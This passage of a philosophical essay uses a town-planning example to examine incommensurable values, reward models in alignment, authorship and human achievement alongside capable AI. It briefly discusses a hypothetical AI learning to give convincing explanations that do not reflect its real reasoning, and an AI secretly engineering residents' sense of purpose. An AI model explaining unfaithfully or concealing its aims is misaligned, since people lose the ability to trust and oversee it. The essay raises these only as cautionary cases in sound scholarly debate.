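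Better planning can make the weight matter less. If the system found a plan that fitted the flats inside the dairy's old walls and scored 88 on homes and 78 on heritage, that plan would beat both A and B at any weight on homes between 0.05 and 0.96, so residents who disagreed strongly about heritage could all support it. Greater efficiency can therefore resolve what looked like conflicts of principle, and Berlin's examples do not show how many would remain. But unless one plan is best on every count, some choices on the new frontier will still depend on the weight.

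### The small-improvement argument

Some residents have thought hard about A and B and do not consider either better, but the two plans may still not be equally good. Now the system finds room for a few more flats in A, which raises its score for homes from 90 to 92. The new plan, A+, is clearly better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But many of these residents would still not say that it is, and if they are right, A and B were never equally good.

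A small improvement to one option is enough to break a real tie. Someone who cannot choose between two ten-pound notes will take the one that comes with a free pencil. Rabinowicz discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's version of the argument, which compares two artists and a third who is a slightly improved version of one of them.

No single weight fits what these residents think. At a weight of five ninths on homes, A and B tie with about 63.3 points each, but A+ gets about 64.4. Suppose instead that every weight on homes from 0.5 to 0.6 is acceptable, and that one plan is better than another only if it scores higher at all of these weights. Then, exactly as the residents judge, B is better than C and A+ is better than A, but neither A nor A+ is better or worse than B. Rabinowicz notes that more complicated numerical representations, such as lists of numbers, may still be possible where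 a single number fails.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz treats two options as incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option, like A+, that is better than one of them but not the other. He holds that reason then permits either choice, though the choice can still matter greatly, as it may to someone deciding between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Raz adds that some relationships partly consist in refusing certain comparisons, so someone who treats friendship as comparable with money is incapable of having friends. This example is less persuasive, because people who would never sell a friend may simply think that friendship is worth more.

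Chang draws a different conclusion in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). She argues that besides better, worse and equally good there is a fourth relation, being on a par. Applied to the town, her argument starts with a poor plan that scores 40 on homes and 30 on heritage. B is better on both counts, so the two are comparable. The plan's score for homes then rises one point at a time until the plan becomes A. According to Chang, such a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so A and B must be comparable too. The small-improvement argument has already ruled out the other three relations, which leaves parity.

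The argument is weakest in its claim about small changes. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Someone who thinks that A and B are incomparable can likewise say that comparability ends somewhere along the series, even if nobody can say where. Parity matters more in Chang's later work, where she argues that people who face options on a par can commit to one and so give themselves a reason to choose it. A town that committed itself to its past might then have a new reason to prefer B.

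### Utility without completeness

The usual theory of rational choice rules all this out by assuming completeness, the axiom that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern combined completeness with three other conditions, on consistency and on how preferences respond to risk. Anyone who satisfies all four chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of a single number, her utility.

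The economist Robert Aumann found completeness the most doubtful of these axioms, even as an ideal. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), he dropped it and showed that, under his other conditions, there is still a utility function that gives the better option a higher number whenever one option is better. But an option can also have a higher number without being better. In the town, the equal-weights formula and the formula with 0.6 on homes both put B above C and A+ above A. They disagree about A and B, which the residents have not ranked. A system that maximises either formula will never choose a plan that the residents consider worse than another available one. But it will also pick a winner between A and B, and someone who sees only the totals could wrongly conclude that the winning plan is better.

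The standard defence of completeness is that people with incomplete rankings can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Suppose the council has approved A+. It switches to B, which it does not consider worse, and later from B to A for the same reason. It now has a plan that everyone considers worse than A+. Treating a lack of ranking as permission to swap freely is therefore risky. But the council could avoid the loss by remembering which options it has given up and refusing to move to anything worse than any of them. So the argument gives it a reason to keep a record of its choices, but hardly a reason to assign heritage an exact value.

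### Ignorance, vagueness and everyday choices

Some philosophers reply that the gaps are only in our knowledge. There may be a correct rate of exchange between homes and heritage that the residents have not found, and A+ may be better than B without their noticing. If so, a very capable AI system could tell them. Chang answers with the case of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither better, even when the coffee is made slightly more fragrant. Ignorance seems unlikely here, because she is presumably the authority on what tastes better to her. But homes and heritage are not matters of taste, so residents could be wrong about them. The reply is hard to refute, but its defenders still need to explain what would make one rate correct.

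The philosopher John Broome defends a different reply, that apparent incommensurability is really vagueness. His argument can be applied to a row of housing plans that all score 30 on heritage, with scores for homes rising from 40 to 90. B is better than the first plan but stops being better at some point along the row. If the acceptable weights ran from exactly 0.5 to exactly 0.6, that point would fall between homes scores of 83 and 84. Nobody could defend so precise a limit, so there seems to be a range of scores where it is unclear whether B is better. In that range, it is false that the housing plan is better than B, but not clearly false that B is better. Broome holds that this difference is enough to make B better, just as the slightest tilt of a pair of scales is enough to show that one object is heavier. B is then better throughout the range, so the range was not vague after all.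 A region where it is definitely true that neither plan is better must therefore have a sharp edge. Broome finds such an edge incredible, and concludes that there is no such region, only one where it is vague which plan is better.

Philosophers dispute the crucial step, the comparison with scales. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on Broome's argument and sets out a formal model that allows for both incommensurability and vagueness. But a critic of the small-improvement argument does not need Broome's full conclusion. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the more modest point that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". That seems correct, since the residents would hesitate between A+ and B in either case.

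If "better than" is vague between A and B, that makes less difference to the town than one might expect, because the system still cannot find out which plan is better by learning more. In the same way, it could not find the exact number of hairs that separates bald men from the rest. Someone would have to draw a line. Of the two replies, only the one about ignorance implies that there is a fact about which plan is better for the system to discover.

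A third reply is that a pluralist can accept a single overall ranking. This is true, and people who oppose optimisation in the name of pluralism often overlook it. A resident can think that homes and heritage are both basic values and also that a point for homes is worth one and a half points for heritage. She will choose A, and she can still regret the dairy. Plurality alone is therefore no objection to letting a machine maximise a score. But the reply shows only that a complete ranking is possible, not that the residents have one or should adopt one. Even if each resident had one, the town might not, because half could rank A first and the other half B.

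The remaining reply is that people make such trade-offs every day. Councils choose between housing and old buildings, and families give up a garden for a shorter journey to work. Many of these choices are easy, and nearly everyone would demolish one ugly bus shelter to house 500 families, even if homes and heritage have no common unit. This is good evidence against the view that different values can never be compared, but incompleteness requires only that some pairs have no ranking. A choice also does not prove that the chooser had a ranking. If the council picks A, an economist can calculate that it acted as if homes had a weight above five ninths. The council may have had no such weight, and may choose the other way next year without having changed its values. A better test is whether small improvements to an option tip the council's decisions, as they would if the options had been tied.

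### Pluralism in AI alignment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main methods researchers use to align AI systems with human values, raises the problem of completeness. People compare pairs of outputs from a model. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a number that predicts these choices, and developers then train the original model to produce outputs with high numbers. Any two numbers are either equal or ordered, so the method cannot leave two outputs unranked. If half the residents chose A and half chose B, the reward model would tend to give the two plans the same number. Everyone prefers A+ to A, so A+ would get a higher number and also rank above B, which is the judgement the residents refuse to make in the small-improvement argument.

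In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what alignment research assumes about value. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers on training models with human feedback. They ranked these by citation count, dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% relied on maximising utility, sometimes without acknowledging it.

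The last two figures are probably inflated because Smart and colleagues sampled papers that cite well-known work on learning from preferences, and such papers are likely to use preferences themselves. The percentages may therefore not hold for alignment research in general. The study is also a poor guide to how many papers assume monism, because the people who read the papers for it agreed on that question only 54% of the time. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures they list average about 70%. They also say that optimising for preferences commits researchers to a monist view of values, which confuses two of the claims separated above. A formula that gives homes a weight of 0.6 and heritage a weight of 0.4 contains two values, but using it still assumes that every pair of plans can be ranked.

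In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed statement of human values, whether a reward model or a list of written principles, can keep an AI system reliably aligned as it becomes more capable. Part of the argument relies on Berlin. A developer might respond to pluralism by having the system keep the whole Pareto frontier instead of a single score, but the system still has to choose from that frontier when it acts. Spizzirri sees three ways to do this, each with a problem. The system can use a hidden weight, which brings back the common scale; choose arbitrarily, in which case it can no longer be said to follow human values; or ask people each time, which becomes impractical as decisions multiply. On this view, written principles also fail, because an instruction to be both helpful and harmless provides no way to resolve conflicts between the two.

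The objection about hidden weights is right, and the three plans illustrate it. The other two objections are less convincing. If A and B are both acceptable by the residents' own values, a system that tosses a coin between them does not violate those values, as long as it never later chooses something worse than the option it gave up. Asking people would be impractical for an assistant that makes millions of decisions a day, but a town could vote on its old dairy. Spizzirri is also too quick to infer that there is no consistent ranking because there is no common measure, since trumping gives a ranking without a common measure.

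Spizzirri's other main worry is that values change their meaning in a world that AI has changed. Developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains itself clearly. Later it might learn to give clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. The original specification doesn't distinguish clear explanations from faithful ones, which people now need to do. Spizzirri concludes that a specification fails when it stops responding to the process it governs, and that periodic retraining only replaces one fixed target with a newer one. Spizzirri acknowledges that we don't yet know whether anyone can build a system whose values stay open in the required sense. It is also unclear why frequent revision by people wouldn't be enough for a slow-moving matter like town planning.

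Other writers would avoid fixing the weights in advance. Heylighen thinks AI systems may come to make better decisions than people, but only if people stop trying to program values explicitly, since language models already absorb many human values from text. This may well work better than a list of 24 criteria. But a system that recommends A over B still gives homes priority in that case, and residents will find that priority harder to question if it comes from patterns in the training text than if it is an openly stated weight of 0.6. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to represent human flourishing as many goods with trade-offs between them, and to let users and communities decide what to pursue. That suits a person choosing between a concert and a run, but it is harder to apply to the dairy, where residents with different weights must live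 with the same building.

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes pluralism about outputs from pluralism about procedures. A system is pluralist about outputs if it offers a range of answers or reflects a range of preferences. Pluralism about procedures requires that the people affected can challenge and revise the categories, the evidence and the way the system combines their judgements. One of Mushkani's cases resembles the town. Participants from 30 community organisations produced 634 ideas about good public spaces and reduced them to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. They then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and researchers trained an image generator on the majority votes. People preferred the trained model's images more often than the untrained model's, but many comparisons were neutral.

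Mushkani observes that a neutral answer might express uncertainty, a balanced trade-off or too little information in the picture. It might also mean that neither image was better but the two were not equal, and simply recording a tie would lose that distinction. The case comes from Mushkani's own earlier research and serves as an illustration, not an independent test. It does not show that the training failed, and Mushkani does not claim that it did. But it does show how a project can consult people at length and then lose some of what they said when someone turns their answers into scores.

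Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, worry about the opposite danger, that respect for plural values will lead developers to build in bad ones. They cite survey data in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that it is never justifiable to accept a bribe in the course of one's duties. They do not want these attitudes to lead an AI system in either country to help with bribery. They propose that the system should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which it may not give up to get better results. In Griffin's terms, honesty trumps competence. Kazeev and Phan concede, however, that in practice the strictness of the standard has to be a compromise, since people would abandon an assistant that refused to write a sales pitch.

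Kazeev and Phan respond to the charge that such a floor merely reflects Western culture by arguing that each item can be checked against something outside people's preferences. Accuracy can be checked against reality, for instance, and competence against outcomes. This explains how one could tell whether a system meets the floor, but not why these items belong in it. The number of chimneys in a town can also be checked against reality, but nobody would make it a fixed goal for AI. Their better argument is that people say they want accurate and honest AI, even though they often reward flattery in the moment.

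Above the floor, they leave a wide range of legitimate trade-offs in which no external benchmark makes one side right. One of their examples, growth against conservation, is close to the choice between A and B. Their floor would stop the system from taking a bribe from the builders or lying about the number of flats, but both plans could meet it. That would leave open both the choice and who has the right to make it.

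## Whether an optimiser can count human authorship as part of the outcome

If the system let the residents choose between the two plans for the dairy because its score gave points for human choices, it would still be optimising. This is one reply to the complaint about authorship. How good the reply is depends on how much authorship matters apart from what usually comes with it, such as skill, enjoyment and a decent result.

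### Nozick's three machines

Robert Nozick (1974) separates these things by imagining three devices in *The Experience Machine*, a few pages of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In the experience machine, a person floats in a tank while electrodes make her feel that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks her experiences from a large library, perhaps two years' worth at a time, and once inside she believes they are really happening. Nozick expects his readers to refuse to enter, although surveys suggest that not everyone would. He thinks people want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. He thinks they also want to be a certain sort of person, and he says there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. He also objects that the tank confines people to a world that other people have made up.

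Refusing to enter the tank tells us little about authorship, because the tank also gives its user false beliefs, and her novel and her friend do not exist. So Nozick adds a transformation machine, which turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be while they remain themselves. He is sure that nobody would use it and then climb into the tank, perhaps because they would still want to make a difference to the world. He therefore adds the result machine, which "produces in the world any result you would produce" and also supplies whatever its user would have contributed to a joint effort.

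Someone who used the last two machines could have the character of a great novelist, and a great novel would exist for people to read, but she wouldn't have written it. The result machine isolates authorship because it deceives nobody and holds the result fixed. It makes exactly what its user would have made, so using it doesn't change the quality of the result. In the town, it would build what the residents' own committee would have chosen, including the regrettable roundabout. It would also present every argument that each resident would have made at the planning meeting, so nobody would need to attend.

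Nozick is most disturbed by the machines' "living of our lives for us". He suggests, with little argument, that people may want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them. Most people would gladly let a result machine do the ironing, so the example shows at most that authorship of some things matters. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick makes the stronger claim that connection with reality, which for him includes changing it and creating new things, is important whether or not anyone desires it. He doesn't say how important it is compared with a better result, which the town would need to know.

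### Putting the process into the outcome

An engineer can answer by defining "outcome" widely enough to include who wrote the novel. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Amartya Sen distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is only the end state, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process of choice. For example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he will not rush to take it himself. He would end up in the same chair either way, but his preferences look inconsistent only to an observer who records just where each person sits.

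Another of Nozick's examples helps the engineer, though he uses it against the view that only happiness matters. Two lives contain the same total happiness, but one gets steadily happier and the other steadily less happy. Most people would prefer the first, and would give up a little happiness to have it. A score that only adds up happiness would be the same for both lives, but an optimiser can use a score that takes the order into account.

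Philosophers call the general strategy consequentialising. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, the philosopher starts with a moral theory that isn't about consequences, such as one that forbids breaking promises. She then looks for a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts when people never choose an outcome ranked below another available one. To match the rule about promises, she counts a broken promise as part of the outcome and ranks outcomes lower for containing one. Some philosophers do this because they find compelling the idea that people should bring about the best outcome, but dislike the verdicts of utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain. Others want to show that the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is unimportant. Others want to apply the mathematics of decision theory, which requires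 something to rank.

The engineer needs only the last of these motives. He can say that a system with the right ranking will behave as it should, and leave philosophers to decide whether authorship matters because it improves outcomes.

Counting authorship as part of the outcome may seem too easy. If the engineer marks down every history that contains something the dissenters object to, the system will do nothing they object to as long as it has another option, but the dissenters will have supplied the whole ranking. By answering their complaint this way, the engineer concedes that the state of the town is not all that matters. He keeps his method but gives up the claim that his original score was complete.

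Some moral views do resist the treatment. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, takes the outcome of an act to be the entire possible world that would result, which is about as wide a reading as anyone could want. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that an act is right whenever its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, and otherwise wrong. Let *R*ᵢ(*A*) be the options in a set *A* that person *i* may choose. Brown proves that a theory fits his definition just when it meets three conditions:

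- Agent neutrality: *R*ᵢ(*A*) = *R*ⱼ(*A*), so any two people with the same options have the same permissions.
- No moral dilemmas: *R*ᵢ(*A*) is never empty, so nobody faces a choice in which every option is wrong.
- Dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong when someone chooses from *A*, then *y* is also wrong in any other choice that includes *x*.

Dominance conflicts with a fairly natural view of authorship. Brown's example is a rule that permits any option with at least 0.8 times the well-being of the best one. Suppose an amateur plan for the town would give a well-being of 80, a professional plan 100 and the AI's plan 120. The threshold is then 96, so the rule allows the professional plan and forbids the amateur one. If the AI's plan is replaced by one worth 60, the threshold falls to 80 and the rule allows the amateur plan. The professional plan was available both times, so the rule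 violates dominance, and no single ranking of worlds can reproduce it. Yet many people would find it reasonable to let the amateurs carry on unless a much better plan is available.

The engineer can avoid the dominance problem by describing the worlds in more detail. A town whose amateurs turned down an AI system differs from a town that never had one, so the two choices have no options in common and dominance cannot apply. Brown allows for something like this. His model treats any set of worlds as a possible choice, however unrealistic, but he acknowledges that allowing only realistic choices might be another way to consequentialise. With detailed enough descriptions, though, nearly any pattern of choices maximises something, so we learn very little from the claim that the system is maximising.

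### An optimiser that holds back

The engineer's reply is much more informative once authorship has a numerical weight, *k*. The value of an option is then the quality of its result plus *k* times the human share in producing it, where the share runs from 0 to 1. If the AI system plans the town alone, the result scores 100 and the human share is 0. A mixed effort scores 85 with a share of 0.5, and people working alone score 60 with a share of 1.

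| Option | Value | *k* = 20 | *k* = 40 | *k* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed | 85 + 0.5*k* | 95 | 105 | 115 |
| People alone | 60 + *k* | 80 | 100 | 120 |

The AI system alone scores 100 and the mixed effort scores 85 + 0.5*k*, so AI alone is best when *k* is below 30. The mixed effort is best between 30 and 50, and people working alone are best above 50. At *k* = 60, the optimiser will do nothing for the town, because doing nothing gets the highest score. An optimiser therefore need not take over everything it does better than people.

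Like the weight on homes, *k* is a rate of exchange that the system has to get from the residents. It will also differ from one activity to another. In *Free to Optimize*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or an AI system found the cure, but that he does care about steering his own life. For him, *k* is zero for finding the cure and substantial for steering his life.

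Even giving authorship a large weight may not protect it for long. Suppose better technology raises the AI's result to 140 and the mixed result to 105, while people working alone still get 60. With *k* = 60, the three options now score 140, 135 and 120, so the system should take over, even though the residents care about authorship as much as before. They could prevent this by letting *k* rise with the technology, or by ranking some minimum of authorship above any improvement in the result, as in Griffin's discontinuity. Either way, they would have to decide in advance that no increase in quality could justify giving up their authorship.

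### How much of it was theirs?

The formula also assumes that somebody can measure the human share. An example from Yudkowsky makes this look difficult. A very powerful AI system correctly predicts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. Its target for you is at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250, and you earn the rest. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money. On another, your work made no difference, because if you were going to do nothing, the system would have predicted that and given you the whole million.

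Suppose you earn *e*. Under the system's policy, you end up with *e* or $1,000,000, whichever is larger, so below a million an extra dollar of earnings adds nothing to your total. If the system instead gave everyone a flat million, you would end up with $1,000,000 + *e*, which in your case is $1,999,750, and each dollar you earned would add a dollar to your total. Yudkowsky's second view implies, rather surprisingly, that the more generous system interferes less with your life.

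If this is right, the system can't work out the human share just by looking at who did what. It must also consider what it would have done if people had acted differently. Suppose it hands half the planning back to the residents and records a human share of 0.5, but would have stepped in whenever their half fell below some standard. The residents' choices then settled less than half of what happened, even though they did half the planning.

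The residents plan their streets because the score currently favours it, and they would stop if the score changed. This is one reason to think that authorship by permission is a lesser kind of authorship. People have a similar worry about freedom under a kindly master. But permission alone can't spoil authorship, since a local council often holds its planning powers by permission of a national parliament that could take them back, and the councillors are still authors of what they build. It seems to matter more how readily the parliament would intervene, and whether it would do so just because it disliked the plans. In the town, the system also needs the residents' permission, because they can dismiss it at an election.

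Yudkowsky next supposes that the second system gave you a flat million because it had calculated that you would then have exactly $1,999,750, its target. On his second view, this is worse than the same gift from a system with no such target, so the value of an option depends partly on how the system chose it. Yudkowsky accepts this consequence and says that a helpful AI should respect such a preference. An engineer could write the preference into the score, but the score would then have to penalise the system for calculating too much.

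### Effort beside a perfect substitute

The figure for people working alone is 60 both before and after the system arrives, but 60 was the best result the town could get only before. Once the system is available, the residents' planning leaves the town 40 points below what it could have, so doing the planning becomes something closer to a privilege than a service to their neighbours.

This matters most when other people bear the harm. If the 40 points consist of damp in other people's flats, the tenants suffer so that the planners can keep their authorship. It would be worse for a doctor to insist on making her own diagnoses when a machine would save more of her patients. She could decline the machine's help with her crossword, because nobody else would suffer.

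An optimiser can record all this, since a comprehensive outcome includes the fact that a better option was available. But recording it doesn't bring back the old kind of effort. Some of what the residents valued may have depended on the town needing them, and none of the three options now offers that. If the system shut itself down for good, the residents would be necessary again, but only because they had chosen to do without its help.

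Yudkowsky describes a psychological version of the problem, in which help that people believe to be completely reliable can remove the pressure to use their own strength. The system could pretend that it won't step in and then step in when things go badly, but Yudkowsky doubts that this is acceptable even if a superintelligence could keep up the pretence. He says people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do.

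### States that nobody can aim at

Suppose the engineer decides that what the residents really miss is the sense of purpose they used to find in planning, and he sets a target for it. In *States that are essentially by-products*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster argues that some mental and social states can come about only as by-products of actions people take for other reasons. Spontaneity is one of his examples. Someone who tries hard to be spontaneous will fail, because the trying gets in the way. Elster thinks it is a fallacy to pursue such states directly, however desirable they are, and a related fallacy to assume that somebody must have intended them when they occur.

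Absorption in a common project is plausibly a state that people cannot reach by aiming only at it. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* that he did not know whether juries were good for the people whose cases they heard, but he was certain that they were very good for the jurors. If a machine reached the verdicts and the court kept its juries only to improve the jurors, jurors who knew this would have little reason to weigh the evidence carefully and would probably learn less. The same problem faces anyone who treats politics as an end in itself, one of the views that *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) compares. People at a planning meeting have to care about practical matters such as drains. If they come only to feel that they are shaping their town, they are unlikely to feel it.

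People can aim at authorship and succeed. A woman who wants to write her own wedding speech can sit down and write it. Elster's argument applies instead to the states that tend to accompany authorship, such as absorption and the feeling of being needed, so an optimiser that counts only the share of the work done by humans may avoid the problem.

Elster also discusses the objection that technology might produce such states indirectly. A person who can't will herself to sleep can take a pill. An AI system could aim at the residents' absorption as long as the residents were aiming at something else, perhaps by leaving a real problem with the drains for them to find. This could work, but the system would have to conceal its purpose or at least rely on nobody thinking about it. That brings back a kind of deception that Nozick objects to. In *The Examined Life*, he describes someone who takes pride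 in his art while the critics only pretend to admire it, and says that we would not want such a life for our children, even if they never found out.

Brown's definition of consequentialism helps the optimiser because it covers which acts are right without requiring anyone to decide what to do by calculating consequences. If some outcomes, such as falling asleep, are harder to reach by aiming at them, then by the theory's own standard another method is better. So a system with the right ranking could conclude that it should stop monitoring the residents' sense of purpose, which would mean leaving that part of their lives to them and to chance.

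### Whose share?

The human share in the table is a total, so it does not show which people did the authoring. People working alone have a human share of 1 even if three retired architects do all the planning and everyone else stays at home.

Suppose Ana wants to plan her own street. The system can let either her or both Bo and Carla plan their streets, and the results would be equally good. A neutral count favours Bo and Carla, because two people would get to plan instead of one. Ana may accept that this is fair and still have a reason to want to plan her own street that is not just a reason to want more people to plan theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case in which Abe could prevent two other people from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises seem worse than one, but most people think Abe should keep his. Some philosophers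 explain this by giving each person a separate ranking of outcomes. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so his ranking can put keeping his word above preventing the other two breaches.

The engineer might therefore give each resident her own ranking, in which her share counts for more. Brown considers whether such rankings could still express a single goal. He notes that two runners in a race both aim to win, although one wins only if the other loses. He then tries to build one master ranking that contains everyone's point of view, and finds that if one fits, so do many others. Each person's ranking compares only her own options, so it doesn't determine how Ana's planning of her street compares with Bo's planning of his. Brown concludes that, under such theories, each person should maximise something different, rather than everyone maximising one thing, the good.

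A system that serves the whole town needs a way to compare residents' preferences with one another, and their separate rankings don't provide one. The system could count residents equally, which seems a reasonable policy for a public body. But that would be a new judgement about fairness, and the total would still leave out Ana's reason for caring about her own street in particular.

The residents might also see authorship as a right rather than a good to maximise. Suppose the system could cancel this year's vote on the dairy and use the time to prepare two extra votes next year. Total participation would rise, but residents who think the dairy is theirs to decide would not be satisfied. Nozick made this objection to what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", which allows one violation in order to prevent two. The engineer could forbid the system to cancel votes, even when cancelling one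 would allow more votes overall. That would probably work in practice, but it would protect authorship by limiting what the system may optimise.

### Parents, teachers and constitution-makers

These difficulties can seem to rule out too much, because people aim at each other's authorship all the time. A father waits ten minutes while his daughter ties her shoelaces. A teacher who could write the answer on the board in a second waits for the class to find it. The people who draft a constitution set out how later parliaments will make laws but let them decide which laws to make. Everyone would agree that the girl tied her own laces, even though her father could have done it faster, and that the drafters did not write every law that follows. So a weaker party's achievements can be real even when a stronger party holds back on purpose.

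All three, however, are preparing others for a time when they will not be there to help. The girl will need to tie her laces at school, the pupils will leave, and the drafters will die. In Bostrom's post-instrumental condition that time never comes, and a skill that a person will never need is harder to justify as preparation.

Parents and teachers are also poor at prediction. Yudkowsky observes that human helpers rarely steer every part of people's futures that those people could have steered themselves, so some is left for them to decide. But he thinks some parents help too much. A child with a $100 million trust fund still has things to do but may lack strong enough reasons to do them, although not every such child suffers for it. A system that could foresee exactly how the girl would tie her laces, and how every extra minute of waiting would shape her character, would be less like her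 father and more like the system that hands over $250.

### Rules in place of a helper

Yudkowsky's own proposal starts from the law. He had long been puzzled that courts should follow precedent, which seemed as odd as making engineers copy the decisions of earlier engineers. Then he learned that precedent is partly meant to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans knowing the legal consequences. On this view, the law exists to provide a stable setting in which people can improve their own lives, not to make the world perfect.

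He suggests that a powerful AI system might help people in the same way, by giving them a world with better background rules, stable and simple enough to understand and use, and otherwise leaving them to solve their own problems. He remarks that people don't pray to gravity as they do to gods, because gravity does not adapt to anyone's needs. Instead, they learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly.

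In the town, the system might guarantee that no wall collapses, publish a fixed formula for land prices, and leave the design of the streets to the residents. If they put the school in a bad place, it stays there until they move it. Their choices make a full difference to the result, as your earnings did when everyone received a flat million. Ana and Bo can pursue their own projects without the system having to add up their shares. Because the system is not trying to give anyone a sense of purpose, it faces Elster's problem less directly.

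A system that can predict everything might still choose rules because of the particular lives they would produce. The residents would then be like someone who received a flat million dollars from a system that had already settled on a total of $1,999,750. To avoid this, the system would have to choose rules on general grounds, without working out how each resident would fare under them. The drawback is that it might miss a rule that would have spared one family a great deal of misery.

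The rules might also be too complicated for people to use. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that the improvements people want, unlike the laws of physics, involve complicated everyday notions, so applying the rules could take something like a mind. People might then live under an alien judge. One reply in the same discussion was that human judges also reason in complicated ways, but other people can predict them because they think alike. This reply is less reassuring if the system does not think as people do. Yudkowsky says that modern legal systems already fail his test, because no one can know all the regulations.

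He claims only that his proposal sets a minimum that any better arrangement should meet. The proposal is least attractive in emergencies. If the residents' new bridge is about to collapse with people on it, a system that never adapts to individual needs must let it fall, unless it has already made a rule about bridges. Most residents would probably want that rule, another about fires, and perhaps one about where schools are built. Each rule takes a decision away from the residents, and somebody has to choose when to stop adding them.

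## Achievement when machines do the work better

The residents will probably hand over most of the town's routine work, however many decisions they keep. Dora drew up the bus timetable for twenty years. The system now does it in seconds, and the buses are more punctual. The town pays her a comfortable income, and she is free to help plan her street. Has she lost anything apart from a job?

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm would say she has lost a way of achieving something valuable. They call this kind of loss an achievement gap and think it can make work, and so life, less meaningful.

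### What counts as an achievement

On Danaher's account, which he adapts from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, a person achieves something when her action brings about an objectively valuable result, she puts considerable effort into it, and she acts voluntarily. Dora's work on the timetables met all three conditions, assuming she could have taken another job.

Once the system takes over, the result is more valuable than before. Effort and willingness needn't disappear either, since Dora could spend next week drawing up a timetable just because she wants to. But the buses wouldn't run on her timetable, so their punctuality wouldn't come from her action. The condition about results therefore fails, however good the result is, because Dora didn't produce it.

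In their joint work, Danaher and Nyholm list this causal link separately. The result must depend enough on the person's actions and not too much on luck, so buying a winning lottery ticket is not an achievement. They also replace effort with the broader notion of a costly commitment. A professional may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but she has given up years to training. Pointless sacrifices don't count, so Dora would not have achieved more by writing her timetables left-handed. Without this restriction, every labour-saving tool would threaten achievement.

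Philosophers disagree about whether the result must be good. Steven Luper thinks that anyone who reaches her goals achieves something, which would include a successful serial killer. Danaher and Nyholm find it odd that killing could add meaning to a life, but they accept results that are neither good nor bad, such as winning at Go, because these can display a person's excellence. If an elegant game of Go can be an achievement, perhaps an elegant timetable that no bus follows can be one too, though Dora would still have lost the greater achievement of getting people to work on time.

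### Sharing the work with a machine

Danaher and Nyholm think that even the many workers who keep some of their tasks can lose achievement. Some will maintain the machines, much as a road crew makes a concert possible without performing in it. Others will carry out a machine's plans, like warehouse workers who follow a route chosen by an algorithm. Supervisors have a stronger claim to achievement, but not always. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, did not work out the moves it used to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and some of those moves surprised them.

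These examples show that a worker's share can shrink, but her achievement may not shrink with it, because the result may improve. As a crude measure, suppose her achievement is the value of the result multiplied by her share in producing it. (Danaher and Nyholm don't propose this formula, and it ignores the effort or sacrifice involved.) If the timetable Dora makes alone is worth 60, she scores 60. If the one she makes with the system is worth 100, she scores higher with the system as long as her share is above 0.6. Her share might be that large if she decides which estates get a late bus and asks the drivers what is possible. If she only checks the printout for errors, her share might be 0.1 and her score 10.

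Nyholm and Rüther point out that AI may let people achieve things they could not before. But if AI replaces Dora entirely, her share is zero, and no improvement in the buses can raise her score.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest ways to preserve the human share of achievement at work. A factory could let people add their own carvings to machine-made furniture, and workers could take more pride in what their team achieves. Danaher and Nyholm admit that pride in the team may not mean much to someone whose part in it has become marginal.

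### Is anything missing?

Danaher and Nyholm present achievement gaps as the reverse of responsibility gaps. Some philosophers worry that when a self-driving car kills someone, nobody may deserve the blame. There may likewise be nobody who deserves praise for how well the buses run in Dora's town.

Daniel Tigard replies in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* that these gaps do not exist if we frame the matter in terms of responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his more general argument. If a machine causes harm and we can trace it to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame, there is still no gap, because there was never anyone whom it would be right to blame.

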